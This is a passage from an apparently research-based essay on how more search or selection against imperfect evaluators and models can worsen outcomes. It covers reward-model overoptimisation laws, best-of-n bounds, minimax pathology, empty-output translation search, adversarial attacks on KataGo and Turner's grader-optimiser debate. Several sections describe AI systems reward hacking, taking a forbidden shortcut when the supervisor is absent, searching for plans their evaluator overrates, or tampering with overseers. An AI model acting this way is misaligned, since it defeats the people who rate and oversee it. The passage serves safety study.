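best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are positive constants fitted separately for each method. In both formulas, α describes the initial gain and β how quickly the gain turns into a loss. The numerical example without the bug corresponds roughly to α = 1 and β = 0, because its true value rises approximately in line with d.

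With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for instance, the best-of-n curve peaks at R = 1 when d = 2, which is a divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 candidates. The score falls to 0.75 with 22,000 candidates and would return to the baseline with 24 million. It declines slowly as candidates are added because KL grows with the logarithm of n.

The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so Gao and colleagues could predict the curves. They also found that larger language models gained less from selection than smaller ones, but had about the same gap between proxy and gold scores, and their gold scores peaked at about the same divergence. A stronger generator therefore didn't make a weak evaluator safer to optimise.

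For the same amount of optimisation, reinforcement learning diverged much further from the initial policy, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods optimise. The relationship between proxy score and gold score was similar for both methods, so a rising proxy score may be a better warning of overoptimisation than KL divergence.

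Kwa and colleagues try to reconcile these declines with their own finding that reward models have light tails. They favor the explanation that error and true quality are dependent. A model trained for high scores may learn features that the evaluator overrates and people dislike, as in the last column of the bug table. They also mention that a better search might find heavy tails in the models they tested, or that Gao and colleagues' reward models may have had them.

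Later experiments suggest that the decline also occurs without a separate evaluator. Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on human preferences without first fitting a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with a typical error half that of a quadratic curve in KL. The paper measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human ones. One suspected cause was that models learned to write longer answers, but correcting for length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse. Training can still exploit other flaws in a proxy after a known one is removed.

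*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), published in September 2026, relates the useful amount of pressure to the amount of training data. Its experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted divergence, performance is roughly proportional to

√ min(log M, K)

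and this law accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. It held for best-of-n and for a method that shifts the model's probabilities towards high scores. Up to a constant factor, pressure beyond log M brings no further gain. Since log M grows slowly, data is an expensive way to make stronger selection worthwhile: going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises log M only from 9.2 to 13.8. Unlike the formulas of Gao and colleagues, this law levels off instead of declining, so it describes when the benefit of selection runs out better than how much harm may follow.

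All these experiments treat the judgement of one model, the gold model, as the truth. They show how far a proxy can depart from the gold model that labelled its training data, but they don't measure mistakes that both models share.

### How many candidates are too many

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived a limit on how much a planner can lose by using best-of-n. They compare its choice with that of a good reference policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most

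C/N + ε√N

where N is the number of candidates, and ε² is the evaluator's mean squared error on candidates from the baseline. C measures how badly the baseline covers the good answers. It is 1 if the baseline already behaves like the reference policy and larger if good answers are rare.

The C/N term falls as N grows because the planner is more likely to generate a good answer. The ε√N term rises because best-of-N can make a candidate up to N times as likely as under the baseline. If selection concentrates on the candidates where the evaluator's error is largest, the mean squared error can grow from ε² to Nε², and its square root from ε to ε√N. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 0.67 for 16 candidates, 0.20 for 100, 0.33 for 1,000 and 1.00 for 10,000. The best number of candidates is about 160.

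Huang and colleagues also prove that, for any N, there is a task in which best-of-N actually loses about ε√N, so the rising term is not an artifact of their proof. They point out that it may be impossible in practice to know where the decline begins, especially since that point can differ from one question to the next.

They generated 20,000 answers per question and used four reward models to choose among them. The table shows how much choosing the best of 8,192 answers changed the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, as a percentage of its accuracy without selection. They used the mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams.

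| Evaluator | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

Selection usually helped, even with thousands of candidates. Accuracy fell below the baseline only with the smallest evaluator, and its loss on MMLU is uncertain because the margin of error is about as large. On GSM8K, accuracy with this evaluator rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew, while the evaluator's score kept rising. In the other rows, accuracy improved with 8,192 candidates but may have been even higher with fewer.

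Huang and colleagues conclude that best-of-N can be far from optimal even with the best choice of N. If ε is 0.001, its guaranteed loss can be around 0.01, while a more careful method achieves about 0.001. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) measures success and error differently, and proves that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is essentially optimal under those measures, so the two results don't contradict each other.

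Huang and colleagues measure the average true reward, while Sriraman and Block measure the win rate, or how often the chosen answer beats a random baseline answer. Suppose baseline answers are worth 0. One planner always gives answers worth 2, and another gives answers worth 20 in 10% of cases and 1 in the rest. Their average rewards are 2 and 2.9, but both win every comparison. A method that misses a few extremely valuable answers can therefore lose a lot of average reward while its win rate barely changes.

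Sriraman and Block also measure the evaluator's error by how often it ranks two baseline answers wrongly. They argue that this measure suits evaluators trained on comparisons better than squared error does, because multiplying all the scores by ten would change the squared error but not the chosen answer. When answers are either right or wrong, average reward and win rate are equivalent, and both papers find that a well-tuned best-of-N performs well.

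The two papers agree that using a large number of candidates is dangerous. If the evaluator misranks one pair in 1,000, the true win rate with 16 candidates is at most 1.6 percentage points below what the evaluator's scores imply. With 1,000 candidates, the bound is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. Both papers propose methods that avoid the decline at large numbers of candidates. They disagree about whether a planner needs such a method when it uses the right number, but this matters little if the right number is unknown.

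### Training agents on an observed reward

Training can apply pressure through many small selections instead of one large one. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models in small grid worlds designed in 2017 to test safety. The most relevant worlds each have an observed reward, which the training uses, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers want. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut leads through a forbidden tile, and the observed reward penalizes the shortcut only when a supervisor is present. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps, but it can also collect rewards by stepping on and off the same arrow.

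The researchers trained four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The training algorithm sampled four attempts at a time, compared their total observed rewards and reinforced the better ones. Before training, the models scored close to the minimum on both measures, with no comparable gap between the two. The table gives approximate results for the two largest sizes after training.

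| World and model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion parameters | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | 40 | 25 |
| Boat Race, 7 and 14 billion | 22 | 0 |

The 7-billion row for Absent Supervisor covers two of three runs, because the third made little progress. The researchers stopped the 14-billion runs in these two worlds early for lack of money. They describe the gap in Absent Supervisor as narrower in the largest model, but with these rounded figures it is about 15 points in both.

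The results show that direct optimisation of a proxy can create a gap, but the cause differs from that in best-of-n with too many candidates. In Boat Race, the loop earned an observed reward of about 22, when about 50 was possible. The models quickly found the loop, training reinforced it, and they never tried a full lap. A more thorough search might have found the intended behaviour, which would also have earned a higher observed reward. Çağatan and Zhao therefore describe this as a failure of exploration.

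Giving credit to individual steps didn't solve the problem, and neither did asking the model to explore, showing it more of its own history or rewarding varied output. Credit for individual steps couldn't help because it can only reinforce good steps that the model has taken.

The prompts may have been part of the problem because they didn't explain the task. In a separate test without training, the researchers told a much larger model that the aim of Boat Race was to complete laps. Its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22, still well below the 48 that a reasoning model of the same size achieved without being told the aim.

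### Outcomes and decisions under selection

The formulas for best-of-n apply equally whether the "true value" is a plan's eventual result or the soundness of a single decision, and the optimiser's curse works the same way in both cases. The evaluator's errors may differ, however, in their size, tails and direction, and in how easily the planner can find them.

Averaging more outcomes reduces the random noise in an estimate. If a solver has a 50 per cent chance of success from some step, an estimate from eight continuations has a standard deviation of about 0.18, and one from 800 continuations about 0.018. But more observations won't correct a reward hack that succeeds every time, and asking an overseer to rate the same action again won't help if she has the same blind spot each time.

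Measured outcomes seem more likely to have heavy tails. Profit, for example, has no fixed upper limit, and an accounting error could make a bad plan look enormously successful. Kwa and colleagues note that financial returns are heavy-tailed, and that limiting a trading agent's reward to a fixed range would remove its incentive to seek very large gains and avoid very large losses. Errors are limited in both a rating from 1 to 10 and a value model's estimate of the chance of success, but a limited error can still be harmful, as the 10-point bug was. Kwa and colleagues tested only general reward models, so their results don't show whether value models or step verifiers have the heavier tails.

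The direction of an error matters because selection favours overrated candidates. If the bug subtracted 10 points instead of adding them, the planner would lose one candidate in 1,000, and the best of 1,000 would still be worth about 2.3. An overseer who gives low ratings to plans she doesn't understand will mostly err by underrating them. She may reject an occasional brilliant plan, but a larger search won't favour the plans she underrates. Outcome measures can overrate a plan, for example when it tampers with the cameras. This is a good argument for judging decisions, but only when the overseer rates the plans herself. A learned evaluator fitted to her ratings may give a high score to a strange plan that she would have rejected.

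The generator determines how often candidates exploit a flaw in the evaluator. If it imitates people, perhaps one plan in 1,000 does so, and a set of 16 candidates has a 2 per cent chance of containing one. If earlier training on outcomes has made such plans as common as one in ten, the chance is 81 per cent, even with the same evaluator. A limit on the number of candidates that was safe for one generator may therefore be unsafe for the next.

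Choosing from more candidates can be expected to lower the true value when all of these conditions hold:

- The evaluator overrates some candidates by more than the best ordinary candidates can make up through real quality.
- The overrated candidates are worth less than what the planner would otherwise have chosen.
- The generator produces them often enough for the larger search to find one.
- No independent check rejects them before the planner acts.

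## Searching deeper with an imperfect model or value estimate

A planner can also search harder by looking further ahead. In a shallow chess search, the evaluator scores the positions right after each possible move. In a deeper one, it scores positions several moves later, and the planner uses minimax search to work back from those scores, assuming that each side always chooses its best move. The later scores replace the early ones, so extra depth helps only if the later scores are more reliable by enough to outweigh errors in predicting the path to them.

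A deeper search can lead to a worse choice because the world model predicted the wrong states, the evaluator estimated a state's value incorrectly, or the objective differs from what the designers wanted. Only the last is misalignment. A planner with a faulty model or evaluator does badly even by its own objective, so more accurate predictions would improve its behaviour. But they would make the camera-tampering planner from earlier sections more dangerous, because it would tamper more reliably.

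The UC Irvine course notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* describe the horizon effect, a failure of early chess programs. Suppose a program will lose a knight whatever it does. If it sacrifices a pawn, the opponent has to respond, which pushes the loss of the knight just beyond the search depth. The evaluator still counts the knight, so the sacrifice looks good. The program may repeat this until it has given away more than the knight was worth, and then lose the knight as well. The rules of chess are an exact world model and winning is the right objective, so the error comes from the evaluator.

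### Games in which deeper search picks worse moves

Searching deeper does not help in every game. Until about 1980, researchers almost universally assumed that it would, and chess programs did play better with deeper search. Don Beal and Dana Nau then found exceptions, which Nau called pathological. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, scores carried back from deeper positions in Beal's mathematical model were somewhat less trustworthy than the evaluator's direct scores.

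Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, demonstrated the problem in a game invented by Judea Pearl. The board is a grid of squares, each with a random 1 or 0. The players take turns cutting the board in half, one vertically and the other horizontally, and discarding one half. If the remaining square is a 1, the player who moved last wins. Nau gave each square a 38 per cent chance of being a 1, which keeps the game balanced, and evaluated positions by counting the 1s.

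He compared this with a game that has the same rules but a board filled in a different way. Each possible move carries a random +1 or −1, and a square is a 1 if the moves leading to it add up to more than zero. Positions that share most of their history therefore tend to have similar values. The table shows how often the planner chose correctly with 14 moves left, when one of its two moves would win and the other would lose.

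| Search depth | Pearl's game | Game with related positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, a search to depth 12 did no better than chance, although a search one move deeper always chose correctly. The evaluator became more accurate towards the end of the game. A planner that looked only one move ahead was right 60 per cent of the time with 14 moves left and 95 per cent with three left. The deeper searches therefore used better estimates but still made worse decisions.

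A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each position offers two moves, and the evaluator labels positions as won or lost for the planner. Each label has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, regardless of depth or the other labels. The planner has one winning move and one losing move, and picks at random if both get the same label. If it looks one move ahead, it chooses the winning move 90 per cent of the time.

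Now suppose a player in a winning position always has only one move that keeps the win. After the planner's losing move, only one of the opponent's two replies wins, so the planner may miss the danger if the evaluator mislabels that reply. After the planner's winning move, both replies leave the planner ahead, but there is a 19 per cent chance that the evaluator mislabels at least one of them and makes the move look bad. The planner chooses correctly 83 per cent of the time with three moves of lookahead and 73 per cent with five.

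The result reverses if neighbouring positions are alike, so that every position after the winning move is won and every position after the losing move is lost. Three moves of lookahead then give 97 per cent and five give 99.7 per cent. A player with two good moves needs only one of them to be labelled correctly, so single errors rarely reach the top of the tree. In Pearl's game the values are independent, which mixes won and lost positions and makes the harmful case common.

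Early endings help because the result of a finished game is certain. If the reply that punishes a bad move ends the game, the evaluator can't mislabel the resulting position. In *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, Nau (1983) reports Pearl's finding that, in one class of games, the evaluator's error would have to fall by more than half with each extra level of depth to avoid pathology. When Pearl let the games end at random points, the pathology disappeared. In *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology*, Abramson (1985) likewise attributed pathology to the uniform length of such games, and found that an evaluator that recognised some forced wins was not pathological.

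With seven moves left in Pearl's game, Nau found that increasing the search depth from one to five raised accuracy from 76 to 81 per cent when each position had two moves, but lowered it from 59 to 54 per cent when each had five. He also proved that, under certain conditions, the deeper the search, the more likely it is to give every move the same top score, leaving the planner to choose at random. When he treated scores as probabilities of winning instead of taking their minimum and maximum, deeper search no longer reduced accuracy in his simulations. But in a tournament of 3,200 games, a player using this method won only slightly more often than one using minimax.

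Pathology is uncommon in real games, though later research found it in some parts of chess and some variants of the board game Kalah. *Thinking Too Much* describes it as a practical problem in route-finding, where a single agent plans its own path.

More search can also make Monte Carlo tree search choose worse moves. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) tested it in artificial games where they could control how many moves throw away a winning position. When only one move kept the win, more search led to worse decisions in every setting they tried. For example, a planner could choose well with a tree of 100 positions but worse with one of 10,000. The problem almost vanished when each of the other moves had only a 50 per cent chance of losing.

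They also proved that pathology can occur with a perfect evaluator if the search explores very widely. Monte Carlo tree search averages the values of the positions it visits, including many that arise only after blunders, so good and bad moves can have almost the same average. The error then comes from how the search combines correct values, not from the evaluator, the model or the objective. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimate that in 40 to 50 per cent of the chess positions they sampled, more than 90 per cent of the alternatives to the best move changed who was winning. They didn't test whether Monte Carlo tree search becomes pathological in chess.

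### Planning with a model learned from little data

Chess programs know the rules, but many planners have to learn how the world works from limited experience. These planners can make better decisions by planning over a shorter horizon than the task's true one.

In the earlier A/B example, A earned 1 and ended the task, while B led to a state worth 3. Suppose B now reaches that state only 20 per cent of the time and otherwise ends with nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, B is worth 0.9 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.54, so A is better. A planner that tries B only twice has a 36 per cent chance of getting at least one success. If it does, it estimates the success rate at 50 or 100 per cent, values B at 1.35 or 2.7, and wrongly chooses it. With a discount factor of 0.3, B would be worth at most 0.9 by its estimate, so the planner would always choose A.

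The shorter horizon does harm if B really succeeds 80 per cent of the time and is worth 2.16. After two trials, the longer-horizon planner chooses B 96 per cent of the time, while the shorter-horizon planner never does. After 50 trials, the longer-horizon planner almost always chooses correctly in both cases.

In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) explain this as a form of overfitting, in which a learner mistakes accidents in its data for real patterns. With a longer horizon, more policies can look optimal. For example, a task with ten states, two actions in each and known rewards has 1,024 possible policies. If there are no ties, only one of them can be optimal at γ = 0, wherever the actions lead. As γ approaches 1, at least 256 can be optimal, depending on where the actions lead, so errors in the learned model can lead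 the planner to many more wrong policies.

They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the planner's loss is at most

(γ* − γ)R / ((1 − γ*)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) · √( log(2SAN/δ) / 2n )

Here γ* is the true discount factor, γ is the one used for planning, and R is the largest possible reward. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and n is the number of times the planner has observed each action in each state. The left-hand term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ*. The right-hand term is the loss from relying on a faulty model, and it grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The best planning horizon therefore usually lies between the extremes and lengthens as data accumulate.

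To test this, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks of this size with a true discount factor of 0.99. They learned models from 5 to 50 runs of ten random actions each, found the best policy for each model at various values of γ, and measured how well it did in the real task. On average, the best planning γ rose with the amount of data but stayed below 0.65 even with 50 runs. A common rule of thumb puts the horizon at 1/(1 − γ) steps, so 0.99 gives 100 steps and 0.65 gives about three.

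They found the same pattern when they tested Monte Carlo tree search with an exact simulator but a limited number of sampled futures. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 samples, the planner earned the most reward at an intermediate search depth, and the best depth increased with the number of samples.

Developers can use their data to choose the discount factor γ, which sets the planning horizon. Jiang and colleagues split the data into three parts, planned with a model learned from two of them, and tested the policy in a model learned from the third. Choosing γ this way gave results close to those of the best fixed γ for each amount of data.

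The problem in the main experiment was the learned model. The shorter horizon also serves a different purpose from MONA's M-step horizon, which limits what training can reward even when the model is exact.

### Planners that exploit a learned model

A planner searches for the plan that the model predicts will do best, so it tends to favour plans that the model wrongly predicts will do well. The optimiser's curse therefore applies to predictions as well as scores. Suppose one in 1,000 predicted transitions wrongly leads to an enormous reward. With two actions per state, a full search to depth three examines 14 transitions and has a 1.4 per cent chance of finding such an error, while a full search to depth ten examines 2,046 transitions and has an 87 per cent chance.

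In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber described an agent they had trained inside a learned simulation of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. The agent learned to exploit the simulation by moving in a way that stopped the monsters from firing, but this didn't work in the real game. The agent's objective, survival, was right, but its model was wrong, and the same behaviour would have succeeded if the real game had shared the flaw. Making the simulation more random made such flaws harder to exploit.

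Even ordinary prediction errors add up over a long path. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) proposes adjusting the horizon to the model's accuracy around each state, so that the planner looks further ahead where predictions are good. In its experiments, this made learning significantly more efficient than learning without a model and than the other model-based methods tested.

### Exact search in machine translation

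A translation system produces a sentence one word at a time, and its network gives each possible next word a probability. The translation's score is the product of the probabilities of its words. There are too many possible sentences to easily find the highest-scoring one, and developers usually rely on beam search. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to identify the highest-scoring translation. Adding a word can't raise a score, so their program could abandon any partial translation that already scored below the best complete one found so far.

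They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. BLEU is a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Search | BLEU | Missed the highest-scoring output | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (one candidate) | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 candidates | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the highest-scoring translation was empty. Suppose the network gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to stopping immediately, and 0.6 to each word of a good 20-word translation. The good translation has a probability of 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000, so the empty one scores higher. Beam search avoids this because it discards the empty translation early, when ten other openings still score higher. Widening the beam to 100 made the search ten times slower, and it still missed the highest-scoring output for 53.6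 per cent of sentences.

Long sentences had the worst results, with an empty output scoring highest for nearly all those above 40 word fragments. Stahlberg and Byrne also tested other kinds of network, and even a highly tuned one gave an empty output the highest score for 25.8 per cent of sentences. Requiring a minimum length didn't solve the problem, because many translations were then only slightly longer than the minimum. Dividing each score by the sentence's length produced translations of about the right length. On the shorter sentences used for that test, exact search then scored 36.4, still slightly below ordinary beam search at 37.0.

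Stahlberg and Byrne attribute the failure to the network's scores, which would make it an evaluator error. The objective may also be partly at fault. If one in 1,000 training sentences had an empty translation, a probability of 1 in 1,000 would be accurate, but the most probable output would still be useless. The designers' mistake would then be asking for the most probable output, and better probability estimates wouldn't correct it.

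*Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) again describes the empty translation as commonly scoring highest. These findings come from specialised translation systems, which differ from current language models in size and training, so they don't establish how often a current model would rank an empty answer first. Developers also usually sample answers from these models instead of searching for the most probable one. Good answers from a limited search are therefore weak evidence that a model's highest-scoring answer is also good.

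### What extra search did for Go programs

In Go, the rules give an exact model and the objective is to win, so if extra search can make up for a faulty evaluator anywhere, it should do so here. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) tested this by training an opponent to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent's main strategy, called the cyclic attack, gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones.

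The attack could still beat KataGo when KataGo's search visited positions ten million times before each move. One of the researchers, a skilled Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

The likely reason is that the errors are related. In the earlier calculation, wrong labels were independent, so deeper search could correct them when neighbouring positions had similar values. If an evaluator rates almost every position with a threatened ring as safe, searching more of these positions only repeats the mistake. Search corrects the mistake once it reaches the capture, but the capture may be many moves away, and the program may spend little of its search on moves that its network rates as harmless.

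Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to repair the network instead. They trained it on hand-made examples of the attack, trained it repeatedly against new adversaries, and tried a different architecture. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an adversary newly trained against it. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were versions of the cyclic attack.

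These defeats happen because the network misjudges positions, so they aren't evidence of misalignment. They show that a program can be superhuman against ordinary opponents and still make errors that neither a search of ten million visits per move nor targeted retraining eliminates.

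## Planners that aim at the evaluator's score

The attacks on KataGo worked because an opponent searched for positions that the program's network misjudged. A planner could likewise search for plans that its own evaluator overrates. So far, planners have mostly found such plans by accident, while comparing many candidates. In 2022, Alex Turner argued that the problem is worse if designers build a planner whose aim is a high evaluation, because it then has a reason to look for overrated plans. He calls such a planner a grader-optimiser.

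### Wanting diamonds or wanting a high rating

Turner's main example is an AI system that should make as many diamonds as possible. It has a planner that proposes plans and an evaluator that predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. If the planner works as intended, it does everything it can to find the plan with the highest prediction. Suppose the evaluator would predict a trillion diamonds for some oddly worded plan that produces none. The planner would try to find that plan, because it pursues diamonds only as a way to get a high prediction.

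Turner also imagines a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She could make him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, or she could make him care about working hard. In the first case, the boy gains from anything that would impress her, even if it only fools her. In the second case, he still makes plans and judges them. For example, he arrives at school, finds his friends talking about a video game, predicts that he will daydream about it in maths, and makes an excuse to leave. He leaves because he would learn less if he stayed, not because he is trying to find a plan that he would rate highly.

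This problem differs from tampering because it can arise even when the evaluation is purely hypothetical, such as how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan after thinking about it for a while. A planner can't tamper with a hypothetical Einstein, but it could still search for a plan that he would overrate. One known remedy for tampering is to have an agent judge possible futures with its present evaluator, so that it sees no benefit in replacing the evaluator with a more generous one. This wouldn't help the mother, because the boy who wants her good opinion already judges his plans by his present model of her.

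Turner objects to trained systems that pursue the ratings themselves. He doesn't object to using ratings in training, because a reward strengthens whatever reasoning led to the rewarded action, and that reasoning may have been about diamonds rather than ratings.

### The steps of the argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Any evaluator that people can build overrates some plans.
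2. A planner that aims at high scores looks for those plans.
3. A more capable planner finds more of them.
4. Such a planner is therefore safe only if its evaluator can withstand every plan the planner is able to find.

Turner is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent planner, and about 90 per cent confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter. He accepts that a perfect evaluator might exist in theory. One reader objected that no plan could fool an evaluator that gave 1 to a single, exactly described way of sitting on a chair and chewing gum, and 0 to everything else. Turner agreed, and limited his claim to evaluators that have to recognise good plans which people couldn't have specified. Most of the reasons for building a planner involve finding such plans, so the narrower claim still applies to them.

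Rohin Shah objects that an evaluator can make mistakes and still be good enough, as long as the planner can't exploit them. He thinks the evaluator Turner imagines has too little information. An evaluator given only a plan to make a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond can hardly tell what would happen. It would be much harder to fool if it also had access to the reasoning behind the sequence. Shah adds that a good evaluator would reject any plan that made the planner far more intelligent without improving the evaluator to match. Whether people can build such an evaluator is an open question, but his reply shows that the conclusion depends on the gap between planner and evaluator, not just the planner's ability.

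The premise about looking for overrated plans matters because limiting the number of candidates protects only against finding such plans by accident. The limit doesn't stop a planner that understands the evaluator well enough to write an overrated plan deliberately, because that planner needs only one attempt.

For the same reason, Shah thinks a planner's safety depends on where its plans came from, even if it considers only two or three. Turner compares such a planner to a person who thinks of a few plans and picks the one that feels best. He regards this as harmless because the person isn't trying to produce the strongest possible feeling. Both can be right, because a short list is safe when the process that produced it wasn't aimed at fooling the judge.

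### Whether instilled values avoid the problem

Turner proposes that designers make the planner care about diamonds instead of evaluations. Charles Foster made the clearest case for this in the discussion. If a planner aims at evaluations, designers have to ensure both that it really pursues the evaluator's ratings and that the evaluator gives its highest ratings to plans that produce diamonds, whatever plans the planner comes up with. With a planner that cares about diamonds, they only have to get that caring right. The planner will then use its intelligence to avoid being fooled, because a plan that only seemed to produce diamonds would defeat its purpose.

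Shah mainly objects that designers can fail to instil the values they want. The mother might end up with a boy who values challenging work, so he enrols in ever harder courses and his grades get worse. Designers might mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the system for it, teaching it to value pictures. Or they might reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, in which case it would make diamonds during training but later fill the universe with clear quartz.

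Turner replies that values don't have to be exactly right. If one fanatic prefers pink diamonds and another prefers white ones, both will make diamonds, whereas a planner that wants high evaluations will not. This is a good answer when the differences in values are small, but Shah's examples involve a different kind of error. Someone who cares about pictures of diamonds has no more reason to make real ones than a planner that cares about evaluations does.

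Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thinks the comparison hides a conflict that exists in both designs. A programmer wants diamonds as she understands them, but one design pursues whatever fits the evaluator's concept of a diamond, and the other pursues whatever fits the AI system's own concept. The system's plans look free of conflict only if the programmer is ignored. If the system's concept differs from hers, it may find a plan that it rates as an excellent way to make diamonds but that she sees as exploiting a loophole.

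A planner with good values can also make mistakes. One reader suggested that the hard-working boy might read popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him less distractible. Turner accepts this, but says that the boy would want to avoid such an error, while a planner that aims at evaluations looks for errors on purpose. Shah doubts that the difference is so clear. In his example, a system that values diamonds runs huge numbers of factories and considers a cheaper process that adds impurities, so it has to decide whether the product still counts as diamond. Its search for efficiency then also searches for weak points in its own concept of a diamond, even though it isn't trying to fool itself.

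Shah thinks both designs depend on people being able to judge the system's plans accurately. If designers misjudge plans during training, they will instil the wrong values, and if they can judge plans well enough to instil the right ones, they already have a good evaluator. He admits that this argument is loose. For example, he says, an 80 per cent solution might be good enough for instilling values, while an evaluator that a planner aims at might need to be more than 99 per cent reliable.

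The strongest point in Turner's favour seems to be that occasional rating mistakes may do less harm in training than in planning. A wrong rating in one training run out of a hundred is only one of many influences on the finished system. But one overrated plan is enough to mislead a planner that aims at its evaluator's score, because the planner will choose that plan. The advantage of training shrinks if the mistakes all push the system in the same direction, as they would if every picture of a diamond fooled the designers.

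Shah also sees an advantage in leaving the judgement to an evaluator. Designers who don't yet know whether they prefer diamonds or sapphires can't instil the right preference, but an evaluator could favour plans that help them decide. After a long exchange, Foster still considered instilled values more promising, and Shah still thought it unclear whether they were.

### Which planners the argument covers

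Turner illustrated his alternative by sketching a program that values diamonds. The program repeatedly proposes changes to a plan, predicts their consequences, and uses the predicted number of diamonds to decide which changes to keep. Shah asked why this wasn't a grader-optimiser, since each change seemed to be made only to raise the score. He wanted a definition that included approval-directed agents, excluded Turner's program, and explained why only those agents were likely to end in disaster.

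Turner admitted that he was still somewhat confused about the exact distinction between grader-optimisers and other planners. In one attempt to explain it, he said that a grader-optimiser plans around the evaluator's output, while other planners only use the evaluator to favour or reject a plan. He also said that the two kinds of planner would propose different plans. A planner rewarded in training for high evaluations will have learned tricks that work on the evaluator, and may readily propose studying how the evaluator works. A planner rewarded for producing diamonds will tend to propose plans about diamonds. It may still fool its evaluator by chance, but it has had no practice at doing so.

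Shah agreed that the proposals would differ. But safety then depends on what training rewarded, and Turner's original argument compared finished planners without discussing how they were trained.

Byrnes offers a more usable test, based on what the planner's goal refers to. Everyone, in a sense, does what they feel motivated to do, so saying that a planner chooses the plan its evaluator favours tells us little. A hedonist is different because he thinks about how to produce good feelings and does whatever will produce them. A planner's goal refers to something in its model of the world, which can be diamonds or its own evaluator producing a high number. Turner found nothing to disagree with in this.

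By that test, Christiano's approval-directed agent is a grader-optimiser by design, because its goal refers to its overseer's ratings. A system that only learned from her ratings may not be one, because it might have learned to pursue the things she approved of. Shah expects most AI systems in the near to medium term to have direct goals of this kind, even if developers train them with elaborate oversight. If he is right, Turner's argument applies to fewer systems than it first seems to, and the quality of the ratings in training matters more.

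### Persuasive futures and persuasive actions

The argument applies to evaluators of states and evaluators of decisions, but a planner would have to fool them in different ways.

An evaluator of states scores a predicted future. A planner that aims at the evaluator's score looks for futures that seem better than they are, such as a vault full of clear glass that the evaluator scores as if it were diamonds. The planner has to find actions that its world model predicts will lead to such a future, and can't just write the description it wants. An accurate model therefore rules out some false futures, but not the ones that the planner could really bring about.

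An evaluator of decisions reads a proposed action, and the planner may be able to choose every word of it. If the evaluator overrates confident language, the planner can propose deleting the only backup and confidently explain why this is safe. As with MONA, optimising over one step doesn't prevent this.

Turner expects little trouble if an agent has only a few actions to choose from. When a robot can move in four directions, for example, its designers can check the rating of each. But if an action can be as rich as three paragraphs of English, he expects a smart approval-directed agent to find and exploit seriously misleading actions. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰⁰ possible sequences of 200 words. Nearly all are nonsense, but the rest are still too numerous for anyone to check.

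Christiano had expected a milder failure. He thought that if an agent was smarter than its overseer realised, it would only be unable to use all of its intelligence to devise excellent plans, and the designers could fix this by experimenting. On Turner's account, the agent would use the spare intelligence to persuade the overseer.

### Rating an action that the agent did not take

An overseer's rating can also be wrong because the agent has tampered with her or with the equipment that records her answer. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed addressing this by separating the action the overseer rates from the action the agent takes. Ngo, who argued against training on approval that same year, was a co-author.

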